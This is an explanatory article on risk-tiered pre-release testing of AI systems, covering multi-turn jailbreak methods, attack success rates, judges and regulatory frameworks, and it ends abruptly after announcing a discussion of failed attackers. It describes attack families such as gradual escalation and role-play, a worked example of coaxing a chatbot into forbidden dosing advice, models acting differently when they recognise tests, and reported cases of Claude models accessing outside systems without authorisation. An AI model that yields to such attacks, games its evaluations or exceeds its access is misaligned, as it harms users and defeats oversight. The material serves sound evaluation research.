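# Risk-Tiered Pre-Release Testing of AI Systems with Multi-Turn Adversarial and Long-Context Evaluations

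## Pre-release tests, conversations and risk tiers

Pre-release testing is how an AI developer finds out, before the public gets access, whether people could lead a system into harmful behaviour. Most of these systems are large language models, programs that take in text and produce text in reply, and that increasingly use tools and run code. In *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, lists the decisions that rest on such tests: whether a model is ready to deploy, which protections ship with it, and what the next round of safety training and research should focus on. Developers rarely test only once. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Patricia Paskov, director of standards at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, says they test, fix what they find, and test again before they decide on a release.

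For years the typical test sent a model one message and graded one reply. But people talk to these systems for an hour, ask again after a refusal, and paste in whole reports. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes the company as saying that "a model that handles the first message well may respond inappropriately by the fifth."

### Capability, propensity and safeguards

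A capability test measures what a model can do. To find out whether a model could help a criminal break into a company's network, developers give it hacking exercises and count how many it solves. The count depends on how hard the testers try, since a model may fail when given only a bare instruction but succeed with good tools and ten attempts. Researchers call this effort elicitation, and a low score after weak elicitation is poor evidence that the model lacks the skill.

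A propensity test measures what a model tends to do under conditions like those of real use. Most of what developers call safety evaluation is propensity testing. Anthropic, for example, defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, as opposed to its specific capabilities. Anthropic's open-source tool Petri puts a model through invented scenarios that run over many turns. *Petri 2.0* (2026) adds 70 scenarios and makes the existing approach more realistic, because evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, may change how the model behaves.

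An AI agent's propensities vary with circumstances, and nobody can foresee all of them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that the less a deployer knows about the conditions an agent will meet, the more its tests have to measure capability rather than propensity.

A safeguard is anything that keeps a model from causing harm, and a safeguard test measures how well it holds up when someone attacks it. Safeguards include refusal training, which changes the model itself, and external measures such as input and output filters and monitoring accounts for misuse. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes an external safeguard. After each reply, Claude gets a short instruction to assess the safety of the conversation, and its answer includes a priority score for human reviewers. On Claude Fable 5, with a false alarm rate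 of 1%, this method caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had marked as possibly harmful, and 94% of the most urgent ones. Because the assessment comes after the reply, a test that grades only the replies will miss any protection it adds.

Testers red team a system by attacking its safeguards as an adversary would. In a November 2026 account of the practice, Business Standard mentions misleading instructions, role-playing and repeated questioning. People can do this by hand, but software, often another language model, can do it at far greater volume.

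The results of capability tests help determine which safeguards need testing. A model that cannot plan a cyberattack needs no filter against planning one. If a model scores high on hacking tests, NPR explains, its developer might make it decline certain tasks for the general public. Red teamers can then try to get around those refusals.

In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) show how far propensity and safeguard results can diverge. They sent eight models 264 hazardous requests, first in plain words and then rewritten with jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting round a model's refusals. The share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. The largest rise was in violent crimes, the category that looked safest in plain wording, where the rate went from 1.56% to 16.67%. However, three models gave fewer unsafe replies to the jailbreaks than to the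 plain requests. The team could not tell whether those models had recognised the attacks or failed to understand the disguised requests, and a misreading by the grading software would also explain the pattern.

### A pharmacy chatbot, tested in three settings

Suppose a pharmacy chain puts a chatbot on its website. The chatbot may repeat the dosing information on a medicine's printed label, but it is forbidden to give any other dosing advice and must refer anyone who wants more to a pharmacist. Most people who ask for further advice will mean no harm. Anthropic uses a question about the right dose of a drug as its example of a request with harmless intent and a high risk of unintended harm.

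In the simplest test, a tester sends one message asking whether an adult with a bad headache can exceed the maximum dose on the label. The chatbot declines and suggests asking a pharmacist. A turn is one user message and the model's reply, so this is a single-turn test, and the chatbot passes.

A second tester has the same goal and eight turns to reach it. She starts by asking what the medicine does and how long it lasts, mentions a relative who has taken it for years, and builds on the chatbot's answers. Her eighth question may look innocent to anyone who has not read the first seven. In a multi-turn adversarial test like this one, the attacker, a person or a program, pursues a forbidden goal over several turns and adapts to the replies.

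Such a test needs limits on turns, retries, restarts and total messages. The turn cap is the largest number of turns a conversation may have, here eight. A retry is a second attempt at the same turn after a refusal, with the earlier conversation still in place. A restart is a new conversation with the same goal and an empty history. The interaction budget is the total number of messages the attacker may send for one goal. With eight turns, two retries per conversation and four restarts, the tester can send ten messages in each of five conversations, so her budget is 50 messages.

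In the third test, someone uploads a 300-page hospital drug manual and then sends the headache question from the first test, word for word. Models process text in tokens, units that are often a word or part of one. At 500 words a page and about three quarters of a word per token, the manual is about 200,000 tokens long. Context length is the number of tokens in a model's input when it replies, including documents, tool outputs and earlier turns. In the first test it was perhaps a few hundred, if the chatbot's standing instructions were short.

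Recent models accept inputs of this size, up to hundreds of thousands or millions of tokens. In *HELM Long Context*, Mai and Attia (2025) warn that a model that accepts a long input may not use it well, since earlier long-context models failed at simple tasks such as finding one planted fact in a long text. The pharmacy's manual also contains doses meant for patients under a doctor's supervision, and the chatbot would break its rule by repeating one, even if the dose is accurate.

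### Judges and attack success rates

A judge decides whether each reply counts as a failure. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* compares three kinds of judge: code, people and language models. In the pharmacy example, a few lines of code could search each reply for a number followed by "mg". This is fast, cheap and repeatable, but it would flag a chatbot that correctly quotes the label and miss one that recommends "another tablet". A pharmacist would judge both replies correctly, but would be slower and more expensive. A language model can handle loose wording and large volumes, but its verdicts can vary from run to run, and its operators need to check them against human verdicts.

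Evaluators of multi-turn conversations must also decide whether to judge each reply or the whole exchange. According to Business Standard, Anthropic recommends assessing the complete conversation and fails a model that gives an inappropriate response at any point.

The usual summary figure is the attack success rate, or ASR. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, give it a standard form:

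$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f(x_i),\,y\big)$$

Here *y* is the forbidden behaviour, *x*ᵢ is one of *N* test prompts, *f*(*x*ᵢ) is the model's reply, and *c* is the judge, which returns 1 if the reply exhibits the behaviour and 0 if it does not. The ASR is the share of prompts that elicited the behaviour.

When testers make repeated attempts at the same goal, the ASR per attempt can differ widely from the ASR per goal. Suppose the pharmacy's testers pick 20 medicines, treat each as a separate goal, and hold ten conversations about each. The chatbot gives way in 12 of the 200 conversations, and those 12 involve eight different medicines. Its ASR is 6% of attempts and 40% of goals. A reader who wants to know how often an ordinary exchange goes wrong needs the first figure, while one worried about a persistent attacker needs the second, so a report has to state the denominator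 for its ASR to be useful to either.

The judge is never perfect either. Maple and colleagues used a panel of language models as the judge, and they report that it passed 16.4% of unsafe replies as safe and flagged 37.9% of safe replies as unsafe. Those error rates cannot have held for the whole benchmark. A judge that flagged 37.9% of safe replies would have rated at least that share of all replies unsafe, but the benchmark's overall unsafe-response rate under attack was 18.65%. The judge must have flagged a smaller share of safe replies in the benchmark than in the sample used to measure its errors. The size of the difference is unknown, which is a good reason to follow the team's advice not to treat the unsafe-response rates as precise.

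### Why the single prompt became the unit

A single-turn test consists of a prompt, a reply and a rule for grading, and Anthropic says these were the main tests for earlier language models. They are cheap to run because each item needs only one request to the model, and thousands of items can run in parallel. They are also repeatable, because every model gets exactly the same prompts. In a conversation, the tester's second message depends on the model's first reply, so two models almost never get the same test. A short reply is also easier to judge than a long transcript.

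Speed matters when a release date is near. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a group that studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biology capabilities, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model, while a voluntary standard in the field describes 20 or more as often necessary.

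HarmBench, from February 2024, is the classic benchmark of this type. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a common scoring rule. Mazeika and colleagues collected 510 harmful behaviours, 400 in text and 110 involving images, and ran 18 red-teaming methods against 33 models and defences. They built it because earlier papers on automated attacks had used at least nine different test set-ups, so their results could not be compared. One overlooked setting, the number of tokens the model could generate in its reply, changed the measured ASR by up to 30%, so they fixed it at 512. They also assumed that a model always gives the same reply to the same prompt. These problems arose in tests with one prompt and one reply. Tests with conversations must also fix the turn cap, the retries, the restarts and the attacker's skill.

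AILuminate followed in December 2024. It comes from MLCommons, a nonprofit industry consortium that builds AI benchmarks, and has more than 24,000 test prompts in twelve categories of hazard. The pharmacy's first test would fit, since the benchmark checks whether a system gives medical advice without recommending a qualified expert, according to AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024). Models receive a grade from Poor to Excellent, based mostly on a comparison with a reference system, but to earn Excellent a model must give unsafe replies to fewer than 0.1% of prompts. The first version tests only one prompt and one response at a time, and Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, left hazards that emerge through extended dialogue for future versions.

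Nearly two years later, AILuminate still has no multi-turn test. The October 2026 jailbreak benchmark by Maple and colleagues excludes multi-turn attacks and runs every prompt without conversational history. MLCommons' overview page, *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*, lists work on safety, jailbreaks, agents and multimodal systems, but no multi-turn benchmark. The agent work might come closest, since agents act over many steps, but MLCommons' February publication on it was a draft set of principles for comment (MLCommons, 2026).

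Cisco (2026) ran single-turn and multi-turn tests on 15 models and concluded that benchmarks like HarmBench and AILuminate systematically understate the risk from attackers who keep trying. Some developers test multi-turn conversations before release. An Anthropic release report, for instance, has separate parts for single-turn evaluations and multi-turn testing. But each developer chooses its own scenarios, turn limits and judges, so buyers have no equivalent of an AILuminate grade for comparing two companies' models on long conversations.

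### Matching the test to the stakes

Multi-turn and long-context tests cost more, and not every system warrants the expense. Peter Mattson, the president of MLCommons, told AIwire (2024) that AI models need industry-standard testing just as cars and planes do. In aviation, the amount of testing depends on the risk. DO-178C, the standard used to certify airliner software, sorts programs by the worst thing their failure could cause, from level A, where a failure could bring down the aircraft, to level E, where it would have no effect on safety. A level A program has to meet 71 objectives, a level D program 26, and a level E program none. The tests also get stricter. At level C they must execute every statement in the code, and at level A they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. A risk tier is the equivalent for AI, a level assigned to a system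 according to how much harm it could do, which determines how much testing and protection it needs.

The pharmacy chatbot would rank low on such a scale, though above a chatbot that recommends films. A general model with advanced skills in biology or hacking would rank near the top, and some laws and company policies already make similar distinctions. A tier starts to affect releases when a developer ties it to a release gate, a rule set in advance for which test results allow, delay or restrict a release. To write that rule, a developer has to decide how much testing each tier requires, measured in goals, turns, restarts and tokens of context, and what the results must show before release.

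## How risk tiers are assigned and what current rules require

Developers mostly assign tiers to their own systems, using frameworks they write. California already requires large developers to publish such a framework, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027. A European Union code of practice sets out what a framework should contain. These rules bind companies to very different degrees, but applying any of them requires looking at much the same facts about a system.

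### What goes into a tier

Risk tiers usually depend first on a model's capabilities. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, describes dangerous capabilities by the kind of person a model could help. Its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. Its higher threshold covers models that could substitute for the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new weapon.

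A dangerous skill does less harm in a model that only vetted staff can use. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's code of practice for the most advanced models, therefore lists how a company releases a model and how easily an adversary could remove its guardrails as sources of risk. Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy, a publicly available system had to pass intensive red-teaming, while access controls and monitoring were enough for internal use and for sufficiently trusted users.

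Tools matter because a chatbot that can browse, run code or place orders can do damage directly, beyond giving bad advice. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* mentions four cases reported by Anthropic in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation.

Rare failures become regular as the number of users grows. If a chatbot goes wrong in one conversation out of 100,000, a service with a thousand conversations a day will fail about four times a year, and a service with a million will fail ten times a day. The last input is how reversible the harm is. The pharmacy from the first section can correct a wrong answer about opening hours, but it may not be able to undo an overdose.

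Suppose the pharmacy now lets its chatbot order refills. The model has the same capabilities and the same customers as before, but a mistake in the eighth turn can now send tablets to someone's home, so the chain has good reason to test longer conversations than before.

No rule combines these inputs in a formula. Under the European Commission's chapter, developers must define tiers in terms of capabilities, and they may add propensities, risk estimates or other measures. They consider reach, tools and reversibility mainly when they identify risks and estimate the likelihood and severity of harm. The same model can therefore pose very different risks when sold to a hundred vetted laboratories than when offered on a public website, yet stay in the same tier.

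### Tiers for models and tiers for uses

The EU's AI Act classifies uses and models separately. Its high-risk category depends mainly on what people use a system for, such as sorting job applications or deciding who gets a loan. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to maintain it throughout their life.

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model belongs in its systemic-risk category if training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). Training compute is easy to measure, but it is only a rough measure of how dangerous a model is. The experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's chapter assumed that its duties would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. They also warned that the compute threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years, many of them far from the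 most capable.

A product whose use is classed as low-risk can run on a model in the systemic-risk category, and the pharmacy's chatbot may well do so. The model's developer would test whether it could help someone build a weapon. That test would not show whether the chatbot still sticks to the printed label after eight friendly questions, so the pharmacy has to check that itself.

Neither category determines how to test a model over a conversation. The Cisco researchers who compared single-turn and multi-turn attacks say that neither Article 15 nor the risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency, specifies which form of interaction to test or how to break down the results. A company could meet the wording of either by testing single prompts and reporting one overall attack success rate.

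### The EU Code, from the first tier to the release

The Commission released the Code of Practice on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that many companies have reason to sign because EU regulators presume that those following the Code comply with the AI Act, which reduces their paperwork and legal uncertainty. When the Code came out, OpenAI, Google, Mistral AI and Anthropic voiced support, but Meta said it would not sign.

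Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation of people; and loss of human control over a model. For each risk, it must define measurable tiers, including at least one that its model has not reached. The European Commission's chapter also requires signatories to describe the safeguards each tier would call for and to estimate when a future model will pass the highest tier reached so far.

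Signatories decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. CSET argues that fixing the tiers in advance at least stops them from relaxing their standards just before a release. A company may still revise its framework, but it must record what it changed and why, and give the new version to the EU's AI Office within five business days of approving it.

While a model is still in development, testing can be light. Each signatory chooses, and must justify, the trigger points at which it will run quick, often automated evaluations. A trigger might be a date, an amount of training compute, a stage of development, a wider group of users or a new tool. The list is open-ended, so a signatory could also use a longer context window as a trigger. If the light tests, post-release monitoring or reports of serious incidents give cause for concern, the signatory must test more broadly or deeply, or go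 straight to a full assessment.

The developer must complete the full assessment before release. It identifies the risks, analyses each one with model evaluations and other evidence, and decides whether they are acceptable, with a safety margin for uncertainty. If they are not, it must withhold or restrict the model, add safeguards, and reassess the risks. After release, it repeats the assessment if something undermines its reasons for accepting the risks, and normally every six months for its most capable models. It can reuse any earlier work that still applies.

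A developer has fewer duties if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already passed a full assessment or was on the market before the Code. It still has to do its own assessment of the model, but it does not need outside evaluators before release or have to give them free access afterwards. It can also skip the six-monthly updates and the public summary of its report to the AI Office.

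To qualify for the exemption, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on lightweight benchmarks of general and risk-specific capability, apart from minor increases that add no material risk. The developer must also foresee no materially different way for the harm to come about, and know of no change in capabilities, propensities or safeguards that would materially raise the risk. A new model could match the reference on every benchmark, yet its safeguards could fail more often by the tenth turn of a conversation. A developer that tested both models only with single prompts would not know of this difference, and the exemption would exclude the outside evaluators most likely to find it.

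Appendix 3 of the chapter governs the evaluations in a full assessment, and its requirements for drawing out a model's abilities matter most when testing conversations. Testers must be at least as good at this as the people likely to misuse the model, and they must test it with tools and software like those it will have in use. If the likely misuser is an amateur with a few hours, ten attempts in separate conversations are a more realistic test than one prompt. If it is a professional team, the testers may need custom software and a version of the model without its refusals.

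Safeguard tests must be as broad and deep as the release decision requires. They matter less when a model lacks the knowledge of biology to help anyone build a weapon. Once it has that knowledge, the case for release may depend almost entirely on its filters and refusals, so testers have to attack them more broadly and deeply.

The appendix also gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate evaluation period for most risks and methods, while SecureBio had four business days with OpenAI's Astra. Qualified outside evaluators must take part unless the model is similarly safe or the developer searched early and found nobody suitable. In that case, the developer must count the missing evaluation as added uncertainty.

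The European Commission's chapter specifies no number of turns or context length. The term "multi-turn" appears once, in the definition of harmful manipulation, where it refers to a model that persuades people over a long conversation. The closest thing to a length requirement is that budgets must allow for "sufficiently long model evaluation runs." A company that ran only single-turn tests would still struggle to show that it had matched a persistent attacker, but the AI Office would have to base its case against the company on general wording.

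### What the companies' tiers trigger

Anthropic published the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes company frameworks like it as a foundation for California's and New York's laws and for the EU AI Act. Until 2026, a model's tier directly affected its release. Under the policy's 2025 edition, Anthropic could deploy a model whose capabilities were sufficiently far below the next threshold. It could also deploy a model that had passed the threshold, once the stronger safeguards were in place and a further assessment had confirmed that they were adequate.

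The current version, in force since 8 July 2026, has four thresholds:

| Threshold | What Anthropic plans to do |
|---|---|
| Help for people with basic training to make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep filters at least as robust as its first generation, and keep looking for jailbreaks through red-teaming, bug bounties and threat intelligence |
| A substitute for the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Apply protections at least as strong to a wider set of uses |
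| Systems with extensive access to sensitive assets that could plausibly carry out sabotage | Report on capabilities, propensities and monitoring |
| Automation of AI research | Assess alignment systematically, build red-teaming that beats its bug bounty, and publish reports that at least one outside expert reviews |

Anthropic set a testing standard that does not require a fixed number of attempts. It wanted its own testers to outperform the several hundred participants in its bug bounty combined, which pays outsiders who find jailbreaks. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company met that goal on 6 October 2026, after comparing an automated red-teaming system with the bounties it had run on its biological weapons filters from April to September. This standard adjusts as attackers improve, but it is only as demanding as the bounty and covers only the filters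 that the bounty tested.

Anthropic's policy does not specify a number of turns or a context length. Earlier versions included more figures, such as requiring testers to use 1% of a model's training compute on elicitation and leave a sixfold buffer before the next threshold. The company dropped both requirements in October 2024 because new research could make specific methods outdated, and adopted the general rule that testers should match the effort expected of adversaries. It now says it cannot specify in detail ahead of time which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

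In February 2026 Anthropic gave up its promise to stop training models beyond a certain threshold unless adequate safeguards were ready. According to TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026), chief scientist Jared Kaplan argued that pausing while other laboratories carried on could make the world less safe, since the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the new version has no effective gate before release. He wrote that Anthropic promises a strong argument that a model is safe, then decides for itself whether the argument is strong.

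His point still holds for the July version, although that version contains some limits. The chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final decision, and the board and an independent trust must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that competitors already pose. Anthropic also commits to delaying a release in some cases, such as when it has a clear lead over competitors with a model that can automate AI research. For most releases, though, test results are evidence for or against going ahead, and no particular score stops the launch.

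OpenAI and Google DeepMind have comparable frameworks, and TuttoTech reports that Anthropic takes some credit for encouraging them. The categories differ between companies, though. Thezvi pointed out that Anthropic's rewrite left out cyber operations, a core test at both OpenAI and Google, and the July version has no threshold for them either. The same hacking skills could therefore place a model in a tier at one company and in none at another, so a tier is hard for outsiders to interpret without the company's framework.

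### State laws and the White House accord

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims.

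New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that the law requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A first violation can carry a penalty of up to $1 million. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028.

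Under this approach, the developer chooses the length and form of its test conversations. California has yet to settle how detailed a published framework must be, one of the questions Ziosi raises, so it is unclear how much of that choice the public will see. If a framework can simply promise "adversarial testing", readers will learn nothing about turn caps or restarts.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised internal controls on its models, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, but Trump called it "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

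The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the four commitments, none of which specifies a number of turns or a context length. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the document does not specify a single testing methodology. The accord also sets no penalties and leaves open who chooses the auditors and what standards they will apply, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). The companies agreed to meet regularly to set common standards, and those meetings would be an obvious place to decide how long a test conversation should last.

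The EU's chapter defines "independent" to exclude anyone who depends on the developer financially, operationally or through management. According to NPR, Anthropic announced in mid-September that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with employee-like access. Accenture also promotes Anthropic's tools to other companies under a separate business relationship.

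### When weak testing produces a low tier

Under all of these rules, a model's tier determines how thoroughly it must be tested, but developers have to test the model before they know its tier. Suppose a model produces a dangerous result in 5% of attempts, and any model that can produce it belongs in the high tier. A team that makes ten attempts has about a 60% chance of never seeing the result (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). If the team misses it, it puts the model in the low tier, where ten attempts count as enough. A team that makes 100 attempts has less than a 1% chance of missing it.

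Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. In its public record of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) admits that in 2024 some of its evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts or prompting the model to reason step by step. The company thought the risk of substantial underestimation was low, and no later harm exposed the problem. Still, even a developer with a detailed policy and plenty of money can fall short on elicitation.

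Better testing does not always show which risk tier a model belongs in. By February 2026, Anthropic found it increasingly hard to rule out that its models had crossed one of its thresholds for AI research, and the judgement was more subjective than it wanted. TuttoTech reports that the available biology tests could neither rule out a high risk nor prove one.

Evaluation is harder still when models recognise that they are being tested. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam, quoted by NPR, wrote that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models when the models believe nobody is watching. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes.

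The best safeguard against weak tests is to base some testing requirements on facts the tests can't distort, such as training compute, the date, the number of users and the tools a model can use. If developers must reassess a model whenever one of these passes a set threshold, a mistaken low tier lasts only until the next reassessment. Serious incidents and post-release monitoring can also trigger a deeper assessment, but people may already have been harmed by then.

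The EU's chapter also requires state-of-the-art elicitation in the full pre-release assessment of every model in the systemic-risk category, so a low tier does not justify testing with only a few careless attempts. Tests at trigger points do not have to meet that standard, so a developer could respond to every trigger on time and still learn very little. The exemption for similarly safe models is also a weak point because it relies partly on light benchmarks.

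Anthropic found that running a comprehensive assessment every three months led its teams to put frequent evaluations ahead of thorough ones. In October 2024 it switched to an assessment after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more computing, or after six months of accumulated improvements. The current policy calls for a general risk report every three to six months, plus a separate analysis when the company releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than the last ones it analysed. That judgement depends largely on tests, so unlike with a compute trigger, the company has to test a model to decide whether it needs the analysis.

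A company can also assign a tier based on a forecast, before a test confirms it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two Anthropic documents from November 2026. A description of the company's newest released model judged that the model had not met the threshold for automating AI research, "though this assessment is uncertain." A securities filing dated a day later declared the threshold met, based on expected future models and the overall rate of progress. A weak test of today's model cannot delay a tier based on a forecast, but the forecast itself can be late. *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* (UA.News) reports that the company has acknowledged that it did not always spot past accelerations immediately and might miss a future one.

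## How a multi-turn adversarial test is run and graded

A model can end up in too low a risk tier because its testers made too few attempts. A multi-turn test can also go wrong if an automated attacker stops pursuing its goal or the judge reads only the last reply.

A multi-turn adversarial test has five parts: a forbidden goal, a target system, an attacker, a judge and an interaction budget. Published attack methods usually come as complete packages, each with its own budget, judge and retry rule, so a higher attack success rate could mean either a better attack or a more lenient test. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) separates five of these methods into components so that one can be swapped while the rest stay fixed.

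### The loop

Every turn has four steps. The attacker writes a message, the target replies, the judge scores the reply, and a control rule decides whether to continue, retry, restart or stop. In the notation of Zhang and colleagues, slightly simplified:

$$q_t \sim G(\pi, x, H_{t-1}, e_{<t}), \quad r_t = M(q_t \mid H_{t-1}), \quad e_t = E(r_t, x), \quad a_t = C(H_t, e_t)$$

| Symbol | Meaning | In the pharmacy test |
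|---|---|---|
| *x* | Forbidden goal | Get dosing advice that is not on the label |
| *M* | Target system | The chatbot, with its standing instructions and filters |
| *π* | Attacker's strategy | Start with general questions and work towards the dose |
| *G* | Method of writing the next message | The tester, or a language model in her place |
| *H*ₜ₋₁ | History before turn *t* | All earlier messages and replies |
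| *q*ₜ, *r*ₜ | Message and reply at turn *t* | Her question and the chatbot's answer |
| *E*, *e*ₜ | Judge and its score | A pharmacist's score from 1 (no forbidden advice) to 5 (a complete answer), plus a note of any refusal |
| *C*, *a*ₜ | Control rule and its decision | Continue, retry, restart or stop |

A fifth component, *U*, rewrites a message after a refusal. The attacker has access only to the replies, as a visitor to the website would, and not to the chatbot's instructions or filters.

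The pharmacy's tester has a budget of 50 messages, with at most ten in any one conversation. Her first four questions are harmless. The chatbot answers them and each reply scores 1, so the control rule continues the conversation. At turn five she asks whether some people take more than the label allows, and the chatbot refuses. She rewords the question and gets a vague answer that scores 2, so the conversation continues. At turn eight the chatbot refuses again, and it refuses the reworded question too. She has now sent ten messages and used both retries, so the control rule starts a new conversation. This time the chatbot names a dose above the label's maximum at turn six. The judge gives that reply a 5, and the test stops after 16 of the 50 messages, with the attacker having reached the goal in one of two conversations.

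Small choices inside the loop change what the test measures. A program with developer access can delete a refused exchange and carry on, while a website visitor usually has to continue with the refusal still in the history. Zhang and colleagues also let the control rule roll a conversation back to an earlier turn, which a visitor may not be able to do. Some tests strengthen the attacker by giving it the judge's feedback, which real attackers don't have.

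The forbidden goal needs the most care, because every score depends on it. Anthropic's recommendations of November 2026 start with this point. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, the company wants testers to define the behaviour before they test for it, and subject experts to decide what counts as harmful and what a good answer looks like. In the pharmacy's case, a pharmacist should settle these questions before the first conversation, including whether "many people take two" counts as dosing advice. Testers who settle them afterwards can adjust the definition to suit the result.

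Anthropic also recommends restricted test environments with real-time monitoring for high-risk areas. These precautions matter once the target can take actions. If the chatbot can order refills, the testers should connect it to a dummy ordering system.

### What attackers try, and what each approach measures

*Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that five families of approach accounted for most of the multi-turn results in Cisco's comparison of 15 models. Testers use each family to look for a different weakness.

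Gradual escalation starts with harmless questions and goes a little further each time. It tests whether a model applies the same rule to every request or only compares each one with the last request it accepted. The pharmacy chatbot has this weakness if it would refuse the eighth question when asked alone but answers it after seven milder ones.

Other attackers split a harmful request into parts that each look innocent. For these attacks, the test checks whether the model, or a filter monitoring it, detects the connection between the parts. *SoK* (2026), a survey of multi-turn methods, notes that either the attacker or the model may combine the parts, and that harmful intent is clearest in the conversation as a whole.

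Role-play tests whether a model stops following a rule when given an invented scene or persona. The pharmacy's rule has no exception for characters in a story or for users who say they are nurses. Rewording a refused request tests whether the model refused because of the request's purpose or only its wording. The last family, which Cisco calls contextual ambiguity, leaves the purpose unclear to test what purpose the model assumes.

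Real conversations mix these. In one of Anthropic's examples, reported by Business Standard, a user gradually presents a romance scam as an attempt to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question may look harmless, but together they may reveal a plan to target vulnerable people.

Models differ greatly in how exposed they are to each attack family. Help Net Security reports that the gap between the most and least exposed models often came close to the full range of Cisco's chart. A test that uses only one family can therefore rank two models in the wrong order, and an average over all five can hide an attack family that nearly always succeeds.

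A longer list of strategies does not necessarily make an attack more successful, though. Zhang and colleagues compared an attacker that worked through a list of different strategies with one that repeated a single strategy with wording that varied by chance. Over 15 runs, the two had about the same success rate. The main reason to test several families is to find out which weakness the developer needs to fix.

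### Scripts, programs and people

The simplest attacker is a script, a fixed list of messages that testers write in advance. Every model gets the same messages, so a developer can compare this year's model with last year's. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes tracking results on fixed test sets across model generations to spot progress and regressions. But a script doesn't adjust to the model's replies, so if the model answers the third message with a question, the fourth may make no sense. Fixed questions can also leak into a model's training data, which is why Anthropic recommends new and varied ones.

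An automated attacker, usually another language model, writes each message after reading the last reply. Anthropic recommends this for safety tests, with one model simulating the user so that conversations can develop differently from run to run. Some evidence suggests that reacting to replies makes attacks more successful. Of the five methods in *MT-JailBench*, three planned their messages beforehand and changed them only when something went wrong, while two wrote each message in response to the conversation so far. Under equal budgets and a common panel of judges, the two reactive methods had the highest success rates on all four models that Zhang and colleagues tested. The methods also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reacting.

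Automated attackers cost more than scripts because each turn needs at least three model calls, one each for the attacker, the target and the judge. Tests that use them are also harder to repeat exactly, because testers can reuse the attacker model, settings and instructions but can't reproduce the same conversations.

Human testers are the most expensive. Testing the pharmacy's 20 medicines with up to 50 messages each takes up to 1,000 messages, which at a minute per message is nearly 17 hours of work for one tester, who will not do it the same way twice. People add judgement about which questions a real customer would ask, and ideas that nobody put into the attacker's instructions. Software can match them in some cases, though, as Anthropic's automated system did against its bug bounty.

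Testers can use the three together. At OpenAI, auditor agents with a large computing allowance search for rare misbehaviour, adapting their approach as they go. Once researchers have validated a finding that the existing tests missed, they build a fixed test from it and run that test on every later model without repeating the compute-heavy search. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, guidance for outside researchers, advises evaluators who simulate users to say how the simulation may differ from real people and to check it against real use where they can.

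### When the attacker fails

A low attack success rate can result from a robust model or a weak attacker. *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) describes two ways automated attackers fail.

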